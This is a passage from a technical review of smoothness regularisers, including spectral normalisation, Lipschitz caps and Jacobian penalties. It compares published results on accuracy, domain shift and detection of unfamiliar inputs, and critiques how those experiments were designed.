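| SVHN | Wide residual | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
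| SINS-10 | VGG | 63.7 | 68.7 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| SINS-10 | Wide residual | 68.3 | 68.1 | 76.9 | 75.9 |

SINS-10 consists of 100,000 ImageNet photographs in ten parts, each with 9,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. Because the parts do not overlap, Gouk and colleagues could test for significance, and the cap improved both networks significantly. The gain exceeds six points on SINS-10 but is practically zero on SVHN, which has over 600,000 images. The cap made training the VGG network on CIFAR-10 about 30% slower.

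Euclidean distance is not always the best choice for such a cap. Gouk and colleagues also tried limiting how much a layer can increase the largest change in any single coordinate. This version gave the highest accuracy of any method on eight of ten data sets of numerical measurements, although its lead over training without a regulariser was not statistically significant. The spectral norm cap improved on training without a regulariser on only four of the ten, and it lowered accuracy by three points on a vowel-recognition task.

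*MaxGain* (2018) describes a related limit on each layer's gain, the factor by which the layer magnifies its inputs. It considers the network only on the small region that contains the data, rather than on all possible inputs, and reports better generalisation on several data sets.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues wanted their penalty mainly to protect networks against noise and attacks, and on clean images it made little difference. With the full MNIST training set, it reduced the average Frobenius norm of the scores' Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1. Accuracy on MNIST's own test images (they also tried digits from another source) only rose from 98.9% to 99.0%, which is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, with a larger convolutional network, the results were:

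| Regulariser | 10 images per class | 30 images per class | All 50,000 images | Jacobian norm (all images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 26.6% | 76.8% | 115 |
| Weight decay | 20.5% | 26.6% | 77.8% | 29 |
| Dropout | 24.4% | 31.4% | 80.7% | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 23.7% | 30.0% | 75.4% | 4 |
| All three | 26.1% | 33.4% | 78.6% | 5 |

With all the training images, the Jacobian penalty reduced the network's Jacobian norm nearly 30-fold and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout increased the norm and gave the best accuracy, and adding the other two regularisers to dropout lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The norms are hard to interpret without the margins, since larger scores increase both. Hoffman and colleagues also reused their MNIST settings without tuning them, so a weaker Jacobian penalty might have avoided the loss of accuracy. With 10 or 30 images per class, the penalty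 raised accuracy by about three points, but dropout helped slightly more, so even this gain can't be attributed specifically to smoothness.

Johansson and colleagues compared Jacobian penalties directly with a weight-based one, the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato. They tuned each method by grid search and ran it five times. The accuracies below are averages, with the standard deviation between runs:

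| Penalty on | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, spectral norm | 90.20 ± 0.61 | 96.61 ± 0.14 | 91.10 ± 0.06 |
| Jacobian, Frobenius norm | 90.21 ± 0.69 | 96.39 ± 0.08 | 91.00 ± 0.16 |
| Each layer's spectral norm | 89.37 ± 0.70 | 95.72 ± 0.21 | 90.66 ± 0.26 |
| All weights (weight decay) | 89.94 ± 0.76 | 95.58 ± 0.05 | 90.64 ± 0.30 |
| Nothing | 88.59 ± 0.67 | 94.36 ± 0.26 | 90.35 ± 0.28 |

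Both Jacobian penalties beat the layer-wise spectral penalty on every data set, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. On KMNIST the lead is far too large to be chance. On CIFAR-10 the Frobenius penalty's lead is only about twice its standard error, and weight decay comes within 0.3 points of the Frobenius penalty. Johansson and colleagues attribute the difference to the looseness of the product bound. This is plausible, but they did not test spectral normalisation or a hard cap, and Gouk and colleagues found that the cap usually did better than the penalty.

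### Six regularisers on eight data sets

The *DREG* study by Martnishn includes spectral normalisation among its six regularisers. It has 960 training runs, one for every combination of regulariser, four activation functions, eight data sets and five random seeds. The networks are small and fully connected, with two or three hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. Two of the data sets contain handwritten digits, two heartbeat recordings and two reviews to sort by sentiment. The other two cover wine quality and adult incomes.

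Martnishn calls some data sets "clean" and others "messy". The messy digits have wrong labels on 40% of the training images, and the messy heartbeats have random noise with ten times the power of the signal. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the p-value for the difference from the layer-wise Jacobian penalty:

| Regulariser | "Clean" | "Messy" | Overall | p-value |
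|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Jacobian penalty (DREG) | 77.61 | 75.19 | 76.70 | – |
| Dropout | 77.56 | 74.86 | 76.55 | 0.19 |
| Spectral normalisation | 77.11 | 75.30 | 76.43 | 0.18 |
| Weight decay | 77.47 | 74.55 | 76.37 | 0.031 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.41 | 74.61 | 76.36 | 0.003 |
| None | 77.39 | 74.42 | 76.27 | below 0.001 |

The best and worst methods differ by only 0.43 points overall. The layer-wise Jacobian penalty beat spectral normalisation in 20 of the 32 combinations of data set and activation function, but its median lead of 0.09 points is not statistically significant. Its lead over weight decay is also doubtful, because a standard correction for five comparisons requires a p-value below 0.01, and the test treats the four results on each data set as independent although they share the same data.

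On average, spectral normalisation did worse than no regulariser on the clean data, while dropout did better than no regulariser on both kinds of data and better than spectral normalisation overall. These averages do not support Martnishn's conclusion that the two layer-wise methods, DREG and spectral normalisation, are the only ones that clearly do better than no regulariser under both conditions.

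The study also treats the difference between the clean and messy averages as the accuracy lost to noise, and by this measure spectral normalisation loses least. But the two averages cover partly different tasks. The overall figures add up only if five data sets count as clean and three as messy, and only the digits and the heartbeats appear in both groups. Even the digits differ in size, with 7,000 training images in the clean version and 3,500 in the messy one. The difference between the averages therefore reflects the difficulty and size of the tasks as well as the noise. Comparing methods within the messy group is fairer, and there spectral normalisation scores 0.88 points higher than training without a regulariser. Wrong labels and random noise are not changes of domain, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to such changes.

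The ranking also depends on the activation function. DREG came first on four of the eight data sets with GELU, five with Swish (a similar smooth function), two with ReLU and none with tanh. Martnishn sees promise for today's transformers because many use GELU, but the study's networks are weak evidence for that because they have only two or three layers and no attention. The study does not test a Jacobian penalty on a whole network or embedding. The closest method it includes is the input-gradient penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss and beat training without a regulariser by only 0.09 points.

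### Fine-tuning language models

Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, fine-tunes pretrained transformers with his method JacHess, which penalises the norms of the layers' Jacobians and Hessians. It estimates these norms with random vectors, much as Hoffman and colleagues do for images. Each layer has its own penalty strength, and the best results came from setting these strengths in proportion to how smooth each layer was before fine-tuning.

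Jukić reports that the combined penalty gave clearly better results than related regularisers on held-out data from the training distribution in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. The models were also better calibrated: their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This extends the evidence beyond small image classifiers, but it does not show that the Jacobian term would be enough by itself. Fine-tuning also starts from features the model already has, whereas the image classifiers learned theirs from scratch.

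Jukić also uses smoothness without a penalty, by stopping fine-tuning according to how smooth the layers' representations have become. This removes the need for a labelled validation set.

### Training-set size

Constraining a network's Lipschitz constant tends to help more when there is less training data. Gouk and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. With 5,000 images, VGG networks with a cap on each layer's Lipschitz constant were about ten percentage points more accurate than those with the weaker regularisers, and the gap narrowed as they added images. For wide residual networks, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty did very well on small samples, but its advantage disappeared with more data. This fits the results on SINS-10, where the same penalty raised accuracy by more than eight percentage points with 9,000 training images.

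In the *DREG* study the pattern is less regular. The table shows how far the layer-wise Jacobian penalty led the average of the other five methods, in percentage points:

| Data set | Training examples | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with wrong labels | 3,500 | +1.29 |
| Wine quality | 4,547 | +0.44 |
| Yelp reviews | 5,600 | −0.02 |
| SST-5 review sentences | 5,980 | +0.15 |
| Digits | 7,000 | +0.42 |
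| Adult income | 21,113 | 0.00 |
| Heartbeats | 87,553 | +0.08 |
| Heartbeats with noise | 87,553 | +0.07 |

The digits with wrong labels account for more than half of the overall lead. They are also the smallest data set, so the gain could come from resisting wrong labels, from the small sample, or from both. There is no gain on the Yelp reviews, which have only 5,600 examples. Martnishn adds that the fixed penalty strength may suit the small data sets better than the large ones.

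This last explanation fits Khromov and Singh's finding that ordinarily trained networks become steeper as their training set grows. A limit that prevents overfitting on a few thousand examples may be too tight for a function that has to fit a million.

### Tuning

Setting a cap slightly too low reduces accuracy far more than setting it too high. Gouk and colleagues multiplied all the tuned caps of a VGG network on CIFAR-100 by a common factor. Accuracy collapsed just below the best value, but above it declined slowly to that of an unregularised network. The best caps varied so much between data sets, architectures and norms that the researchers found no typical range to start a search from.

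Standard spectral normalisation avoids this search by fixing every layer's norm at 1, but that limit may be too tight for training with cross-entropy, especially if it also applies to the head. This may be why spectral normalisation did worse than no regulariser on Martnishn's clean data.

The methods used for comparison need tuning too. In the 2018 preprint by Gouk and colleagues, a wide residual network trained with the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato reached only 9% accuracy on SVHN, no better than guessing. In the journal version, the same combination reached 98%. Yoshida and Miyato chose one strength per regulariser for all networks and batch sizes, so weight decay might have done better if tuned separately for each case. Martnishn fixed the strength of DREG at about 0.003 and does not give the settings of the other methods. Retuning could easily change the ranking when methods differ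 by a few tenths of a point.

### Combinations with other regularisers

The same penalty can give different results depending on what else the training includes. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty scored 0.6 points higher than no regulariser in their own experiment and 0.3 points lower in Gouk and colleagues' later experiment. Gouk and colleagues' networks all had batch normalisation and were trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the CIFAR images, whereas Yoshida and Miyato used such copies only for STL-10. Training on these copies already makes a network less sensitive to some changes in its input, so the penalty may add less.

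In the preprint by Gouk and colleagues, a spectral norm cap improved the accuracy of a VGG network on CIFAR-100 more with batch normalisation than without it. The cap raised accuracy from 64.2% to 70.2% with batch normalisation, and from 56.1% to 57.5% without. This is probably because their method also caps the Lipschitz constant of the batch normalisation. Without a cap, layers in networks with batch normalisation often had constants more than ten times those in networks without it. Spectral normalisation of the weights alone would leave these constants unconstrained.

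In the journal version, adding dropout to a VGG network with a spectral norm cap raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Gouk and colleagues point out that turning dropout off after training requires multiplying the network's weights by the share of units that stayed active during training, which shrinks each layer's Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The cap therefore has to be tuned separately for networks trained with dropout.

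## Training experiments tested under distribution shift

Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks, without further training, on USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits. They enlarged its 2,007 test images from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels by interpolation. Accuracies are in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

| Regulariser | Jacobian norm on MNIST | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on USPS |
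|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 98.9 | 80.4 ± 0.7 |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6 | 81.9 ± 1.4 |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2 | 83.3 ± 0.8 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0 | 81.3 ± 0.9 |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1 | 85.7 ± 1.0 |

The unregularised network's accuracy fell by more than 18 points when the collection changed. The Jacobian penalty recovered 0.9 of those points, within the margin of error. Weight decay recovered 2.9, although it left the Jacobian norm four times larger. The network with all three regularisers was 4.4 points more accurate on USPS than the one with the Jacobian penalty alone, but their Jacobian norms were almost the same, so something other than the norm must account for the difference.

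The penalty did better against random noise. As Hoffman and colleagues added more noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, the networks trained with the penalty kept their accuracy best. This kind of shift suits the penalty best, and Hoffman and colleagues also chose its strength partly by accuracy under such noise. On ImageNet, with one run at each of three strengths, they saw no visible improvement against noise. They suspect the ordinary network was already robust to it.

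### Four objectives, with and without the penalty

Shui and colleagues ran the most direct test of a smooth embedding under domain change. They added their penalty, which measures the embedding's Jacobian at mixtures of training inputs, to four training objectives:

- ERM, with each class weighted equally
- DANN, which trains a second network to tell from the features which environment an input came from, and trains the embedding to prevent this
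- CDANN, which also gives the second network the label, so that the features have to match within each class
- IRM, which pushes the embedding towards features that have the same relationship with the label in every environment.

They used three data sets. PACS has seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes, also in four styles. ColorMNIST consists of red and green digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each of three environments. For each data set they trained on all environments but one and tested on the remaining one, taking each in turn. They chose the strength of the penalty on held-out images from the training environments, so the test environment played no part in the tuning. The average accuracies over the test environments, in per cent, were:

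| Objective | ColorMNIST, without → with | PACS, without → with | Office-Home, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.9 → 54.5 | 77.7 → 79.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 |
| DANN | 51.1 → 55.7 | 79.2 → 81.6 | 56.1 → 58.3 |
| CDANN | 52.2 → 57.7 | 80.3 → 83.3 | 56.3 → 59.1 |
| IRM | 53.7 → 59.9 | 72.6 → 76.0 | 54.6 → 56.9 |

All twelve averages rose, by 1.2 to 6.2 points. Even the smallest gain, for ERM on Office-Home, was about four times its standard error, judging by the spread over five runs. ERM gained least on every data set, which fits Shui and colleagues' argument that matching features across environments makes an embedding fragile and in need of smoothing.

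Two column labels in their PACS table look swapped. Accuracy is 89% to 95% in the column labelled sketches and 64% to 77% in the column labelled photographs. Their embedding was a ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs, so photographs should be the easiest style. Swapped labels would not change the averages.

As Shui and colleagues strengthened the smoothing penalty for CDANN on PACS, accuracy first rose and then fell. On Office-Home, the Jacobian norm also fell during CDANN training without the penalty, but more slowly than with it.

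It is less clear that smoothness caused the gains. In the photograph experiments, the head's first linear layer feeds into batch normalisation, so training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the embedding's features, which alone changes no predictions. The higher accuracy therefore suggests that the penalty did something more. But smaller features also change how fast the head learns, and the experiments do not separate this effect from smoothness. They also do not compare the penalty with spectral normalisation, or with a Jacobian penalty at the training images themselves.

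### What improved on the coloured digits

ColorMNIST tests whether the penalty reduced reliance on a spurious feature, in this case colour. Shui and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the final label 90% of the time in the first environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A classifier that uses only digit shape can be right at most 75% of the time in any environment.

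The hard case is to train on the first two environments and test on the third, where the meaning of the colours reverses. A classifier that uses only colour would score 10% there, and guessing would score 50%:

| Objective | Reversed colours, without penalty | Reversed colours, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.8 ± 1.8 | 29.1 ± 1.3 |
| DANN | 26.7 ± 2.5 | 27.9 ± 2.1 |
| CDANN | 27.1 ± 3.2 | 30.6 ± 1.7 |
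| IRM | 40.7 ± 10.5 | 51.2 ± 1.5 |

Networks trained with ERM, DANN or CDANN stayed far below chance accuracy, so they were still relying on colour. IRM with the penalty reached chance. This agrees with the earlier smooth-shortcut example, in which the flattest classifier relies on the spurious feature.

Most of the average gain came from the other two test environments, for which colour barely predicted the label in the training data. To test on the first environment, Shui and colleagues trained on the second and third, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time. Across the two combined, it agrees 45% of the time, so colour is nearly useless and shape is the best predictor. ERM still reached only 60.2% accuracy, out of a possible 75%.

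The likely reason is that the networks memorised the flipped labels. Shui and colleagues report accuracies above 95% in these two training environments, with and without the penalty, and no rule based on shape and colour could reach that level without memorising individual images. A network that gives each new digit the label of a similar training digit is right when both labels are unflipped (probability 0.75²) or both are flipped (probability 0.25²). That gives an accuracy of 62.5%, close to ERM's 60.2%.

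The penalty raised accuracy in this environment from 60.2% to 65.0% with ERM and from 62.7% to 70.3% with CDANN. Shui and colleagues also tested networks trained on the same two environments at many other levels of agreement between colour and label, from 95% down to 15%, and the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points at every level. If it had worked by reducing the use of colour, the gain should have depended on whether colour was helpful or misleading. A steady gain looks more like the result of better resistance to wrong labels, which also helps on test data from the training distribution. Martnishn's experiments also showed the largest gain from a Jacobian penalty on digits with wrong labels.

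### Penalising some directions more than others

A penalty that treats all directions alike has no way to single out colour. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, compared such a penalty with one aimed at suspected shortcuts. Their method, SITAR, uses a variational auto-encoder, whose features are called latents. They train it in a way that encourages each latent to capture a separate property, such as colour. A classifier then predicts the label from the latents. For each batch, the method goes through these steps:

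1. Compute the absolute correlation vⱼ between each latent zⱼ and the label.
2. Add random noise of size α·vⱼ to latent j, so that the latents most correlated with the label get the most noise.
3. Train the classifier f to predict the label from the noisy latents, and penalise the squared change in its scores between the clean and the noisy latents.

For small noise, the penalty in step 3 is approximately

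α²·∑ⱼ vⱼ²·‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖²,

which is a Jacobian penalty with a separate weight for each latent. If every vⱼ is set to 1, it becomes an ordinary penalty on the squared Frobenius norm. In both versions the slopes are those of the classifier with respect to the latents. In the terms used for embeddings and heads, SITAR smooths the head, and nothing in it limits how strongly the encoder responds to pixels. The encoder cannot escape the penalty just by enlarging the latents, because the auto-encoder's own loss keeps their distribution close to a standard normal one.

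Pal and colleagues used coloured digits much like those of Shui and colleagues, with colour agreeing with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. One latent had a 0.72 correlation with the label, and changing that latent changed the colour of the reconstructed digit but largely preserved its shape. Adding equal noise to all latents did not improve accuracy on the reversed colours, but adding noise specifically to the correlated latents raised it to about 65–70%, close to the limit of 75%.

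The gain disappeared when Pal and colleagues dropped the penalty on changed scores and kept only the noise. This fits the earlier formula for noisy inputs under cross-entropy. The gain also disappeared when they weakened the pressure that separates the latents, because the correlation with the label then spread over many latents.

They also varied how often colour matched the label in training, without retuning the method. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

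| Colour matches label in training | ERM, same colours | ERM, reversed colours | SITAR, same colours | SITAR, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 73.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 27.3 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

The method costs 4 to 6 points when colour carries no information, and 11 points on unshifted data when colour matches 90% of the time, since a network that ignores colour gives up a useful clue. (In their text, Pal and colleagues put ERM's accuracy on reversed colours at about 10%, not 27.3%. Both figures are far below chance.)

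Targeting works only if the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the core features do. In the two-feature example of a smooth shortcut, both features correlate perfectly with the label, so the targeted penalty would be the same as the uniform one. Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, base their regulariser on the opposite assumption, that environmental features correlate with the label less than core features do. They prove that, for one such distribution, ERM with weight decay can do worse than guessing in a new environment even with unlimited training data. A regulariser therefore needs some assumption about how spurious features differ from useful ones, and the only such assumption behind a uniform limit on slopes is that spurious features cause smaller changes in the input.

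Results on photographs were more mixed. Pal and colleagues trained on sets in which the shortcut always matched the label, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the method raised this accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% for recognising blond hair, where gender is the shortcut. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%. They attribute the smaller gain to the background, which is spread across the whole picture and hard to isolate in a few latents.

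SITAR reached 87.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for ERM, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50 and the standard Waterbirds training set, which includes some birds on the wrong background. JTT, which gives more weight to the examples that a first network got wrong, reached 86.7%. Models were selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups even though training doesn't use them.

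Pal and colleagues also tested SITAR on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from two others, with different staining and scanners. Accuracy at the new hospitals was 83.3 ± 2.1% with SITAR and 81.6 ± 0.6% with ERM. The gain is smaller than the spread of SITAR's own results, so it may be chance. They report the comparison between uniform and targeted noise only for the coloured digits, so it is unclear whether targeting matters as much on medical images or photographs.

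### Simulated robots with altered images and gravity

A Jacobian penalty has a different role in a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will change so that an agent can practise on the predictions. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors can build up. If every step multiplies an error by 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by about 117, whereas a factor of 0.9 would shrink it to about 0.5% of its original size.

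Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, prove a bound on this build-up that contains the Jacobian norms of the prediction steps. They then add a Jacobian penalty to DreamerV2, an existing world model, using one random vector per estimate as Hoffman and colleagues do. The penalty covers the part of the model that carries the internal state forward in time, but not the encoder that turns camera images into features.

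They trained agents to control two simulated robots, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped, and then changed the images or the gravity. The table gives average rewards over five trials:

| Change after training | Walker, without → with penalty | Quadruped, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 967 → 967 | 968 → 972 |
| Noise on the whole image (variance 0.5) | 333 → 619 | 194 → 242 |
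| Noise on 75% of the image | 447 → 685 | 170 → 305 |
| Image rotated by 30° | 198 → 226 | 389 → 611 |
| Gravity 6 instead of 9.8 | 750 → 906 | 875 → 753 |
| Gravity 2 instead of 9.8 | 381 → 679 | 329 → 401 |

The penalty did not change performance under the original conditions and improved it under most of the altered ones. The exceptions were the Quadruped, which did worse with the penalty at a gravity of 6, and the Walker, which did slightly worse (883 against 930) with noise on a quarter of the image. The Walker's result for noise on the whole image is uncertain because an appendix gives a baseline reward of 412 where the main table has 333. The appendix also lists identical baseline averages for whole-image and partial noise, probably through a copying error.

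Fang and colleagues compared the penalty with data augmentation, which trains on altered images. An agent trained on images rotated by 10° earned 425 with the Walker at 30°, nearly twice as much as the agent with the penalty. But it earned only 185 with noise on the whole image, and 860 instead of 967 on unaltered images. Augmentation helped more when the change was of a kind seen in training, while the penalty gave moderate gains across many kinds of change.

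These are the broadest gains from a Jacobian penalty under shift, but they are weak evidence that smooth embeddings help classifiers. A classifier runs its embedding once per input, so errors cannot grow over a chain of predictions. The shifts also did not involve a shortcut that predicted the right answer in training and the wrong one afterwards.

### Limits on the weights under image corruption

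There is less evidence for limits on the weights. The closest large experiment is in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which keeps the singular values of each weight matrix close to 1 and also bounds the scaling in batch normalisation. It tests a large image classifier, ResNeXt-101, on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The benchmark's rules forbid training on these kinds of damage. The network with the bounds was more robust than the one without them, and it kept its advantage as the damage got worse.

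Unlike spectral normalisation, the method also prevents singular values from becoming small. The result could come from the upper limit, the lower limit or the bounded batch normalisation.

Experiments with spectral normalisation itself face the problems with convolutions and batch normalisation described earlier. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) combines spectral normalisation with a special output layer, mainly to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledges both problems. Accuracy on corrupted images is therefore evidence about a training recipe rather than about the effect of a known Lipschitz constant.

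*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compares networks trained with a weight-based penalty and networks trained with a slope-based one. The first is Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' spectral norms, and the second is a penalty on the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian at the training data. The paper sets the penalty strengths so that all the networks have roughly the same accuracy on clean images, which makes the comparison fairer. However, it tests them against adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the most harmful small change to each image. Distribution shifts such as a new hospital or a new drawing style change images much more, and those changes aren't chosen to fool the network.

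None of these studies compares spectral normalisation with a Jacobian penalty by training the same network with each and testing it on data from a new domain. The closest comparison is Hoffman and colleagues' test on USPS, where weight decay, which acts on the weights as spectral normalisation does, beat the Jacobian penalty by two points. But weight decay sets no limit on spectral norms in their training, so this result does not settle whether spectral normalisation or the Jacobian penalty is better.

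### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

A gain over ERM is weak evidence for a method if the ERM network was poorly trained. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared set of data sets, networks and tuning rules, to make such comparisons fair. Under these conditions, none of the methods tested beat ERM by a significant margin, and the ERM networks did better than all previously published results.

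Shui and colleagues used DomainBed's code, but their baselines look different from its published results. The figures for the larger ResNet-50 below are those that Shi and colleagues list, with the results for ERM, DANN, CDANN and IRM taken from DomainBed:

| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-18 | 77.7 | 54.7 |
| DANN | ResNet-18 | 79.2 | 56.1 |
| CDANN | ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 56.3 |
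| CDANN with Jacobian penalty | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 59.1 |
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| DANN | ResNet-50 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
| CDANN | ResNet-50 | 82.6 | 65.8 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

With ResNet-50, ERM does better than DANN and CDANN on both data sets, but in Shui and colleagues' experiments it does worse than both methods. Their smaller network could explain the lower accuracies but does not obviously explain the changed order, which may come from the three-layer head, the equal weighting of classes or an ERM baseline that needed more tuning. If the baseline did need more tuning, providing it might also remove part of the penalty's advantage. The penalised networks also have one more setting to tune than their unpenalised counterparts.

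Other changes to training produce gains of similar size without limiting how steeply the features change with the input. In Shi and colleagues' table, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, improves on ERM by 2.6 points on PACS and 4.1 on Office-Home. The Jacobian penalty added 2.0 and 1.2 points to ERM with the smaller network. Shi and colleagues' own method penalises the sum of the singular values of a batch's feature matrix, so that the features vary in fewer directions. It gains 0.1 points on PACS, 1.6 on Office-Home and 3.5 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera sites.

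Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, so it more closely resembles a penalty applied at mixtures of inputs. In the same table, it scores 0.9 points lower than ERM on PACS and 1.6 points higher on Office-Home. Its average over all five data sets is 63.4%, compared with 63.3% for ERM.

The baseline has also improved since 2020. *ERM++* (2023) tunes weight averaging and other details of ordinary training, and reports that this outperforms all the recent specialised methods it compares on DomainBed. *DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) penalises weights whose influence on the output differs between training environments, and reports an average accuracy of 66.7% on similar benchmarks. Shi and colleagues list 66.9% for SWAD, a method from 2021, although the two set-ups may differ.

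*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also observes that standard techniques for improving accuracy on the training distribution work very well on new domains. The gains from Jacobian penalties may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that the penalties reduce ordinary overfitting and the benefit carries over to the shifted data. The results for combined regularisers on USPS and for the mislabelled coloured digits both fit this explanation. To test it, one would need to tune the penalty, weight decay and dropout equally well, then compare networks with equal accuracy on the old domain to see whether those trained with the penalty are more accurate on the new one.

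## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar inputs

A constrained embedding may help a network detect unfamiliar inputs even if it doesn't help classify them. The network could then pass those inputs to a person instead of giving an unreliable label. Most tests train a network on one data set, mix test images from that set with images from another, and compare the network's uncertainty on the two groups. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

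### Feature collapse

If an embedding gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, no method can use those features to tell them apart. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse. In their example, the input has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of the first, apart from rare flips. The embedding φ(x) = x₁ is ideal for classification, but it gives the input (1, 1000) the same feature as (1, 0), even though the second coordinate of (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

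An upper limit on stretching cannot prevent this. The embedding φ(x) = x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an embedding that maps every input to the same point has a constant of 0, so it satisfies any upper limit. Preventing collapse takes a lower limit as well:

c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖, with c₁ > 0.

An embedding that satisfies both limits is called bi-Lipschitz.

The lower limit can conflict with accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that an extreme second coordinate matters if it is a patient's blood value but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The darkened photographs in the discussion of the transport bound raise the same problem. An embedding that ignores average brightness would be robust to dusk but violate the lower limit. The network can detect dusk only if the embedding changes with it, but that change can also affect the head's output.

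### How residual blocks keep inputs apart

Residual blocks x + g(x) offer a simple way to set a lower limit on the distance between outputs. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1, the distance between two outputs of a block is between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the distance between their inputs. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the outputs differ by x − x′ plus a change in g that is at most α times as long. Over N blocks, the limits become (1 − α)^N and (1 + α)^N.

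The Wide ResNet-28-10 that many of these experiments use has 12 residual blocks. With α = 0.1, the blocks together keep distances between 0.28 and 3.1 times the original. With α = 0.5, the range is from 1/4,096 to 130, which still rules out exact collapse but allows distances to become tiny. With α = 1, the lower limit is zero, because a block with g(x) = −x maps every input to zero.

### DUQ and the two-sided gradient penalty

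DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, tries to prevent collapse with a penalty on slopes. It stores a reference point e_c for each class, which is a moving average of that class's features after multiplication by a learned matrix W_c. The score for class c is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the length of e_c and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that score is low. During training, DUQ adds the penalty

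λ·(‖∇ₓ ∑_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

The penalty is two-sided, so it grows whether the slope rises above 1 or falls below it. In a test with two half-moons of points, a one-sided penalty, which acts only on steep slopes, left the network confident far from the data.

This penalty acts on the slope of a single number, the sum of the class scores, because that worked better than penalising the embedding itself. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, the sum can have a slope of 1 in one direction and zero in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it, so the embedding can still collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative. The penalty may work partly by keeping training images away from the exact centre of their class, where the score is flat.

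One experiment tested whether a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 recognised the house numbers of SVHN as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it. An ordinary network with a softmax scored 0.906, and an ensemble of five such networks scored 0.933. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each training epoch nearly four times as long.

On clothing images, with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar inputs, the penalty made little difference. DUQ scored 0.948 without it, 0.955 with λ = 0.05 and 0.932 with λ = 0.5. The ordinary network scored 0.843, so nearly all of DUQ's advantage there came from its distance-based head.

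### SNGP and its ablations

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* introduced SNGP, which combines residual blocks and spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process head. The head's uncertainty grows as the features move away from those of the training examples. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features, making it nearly as fast as an ordinary head.

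Liu, Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to measure distance. If we assume the worst case for labels outside the training region, the best strategy is to trust the network inside the region and give all classes equal probability outside it. This requires estimating whether an input lies inside.

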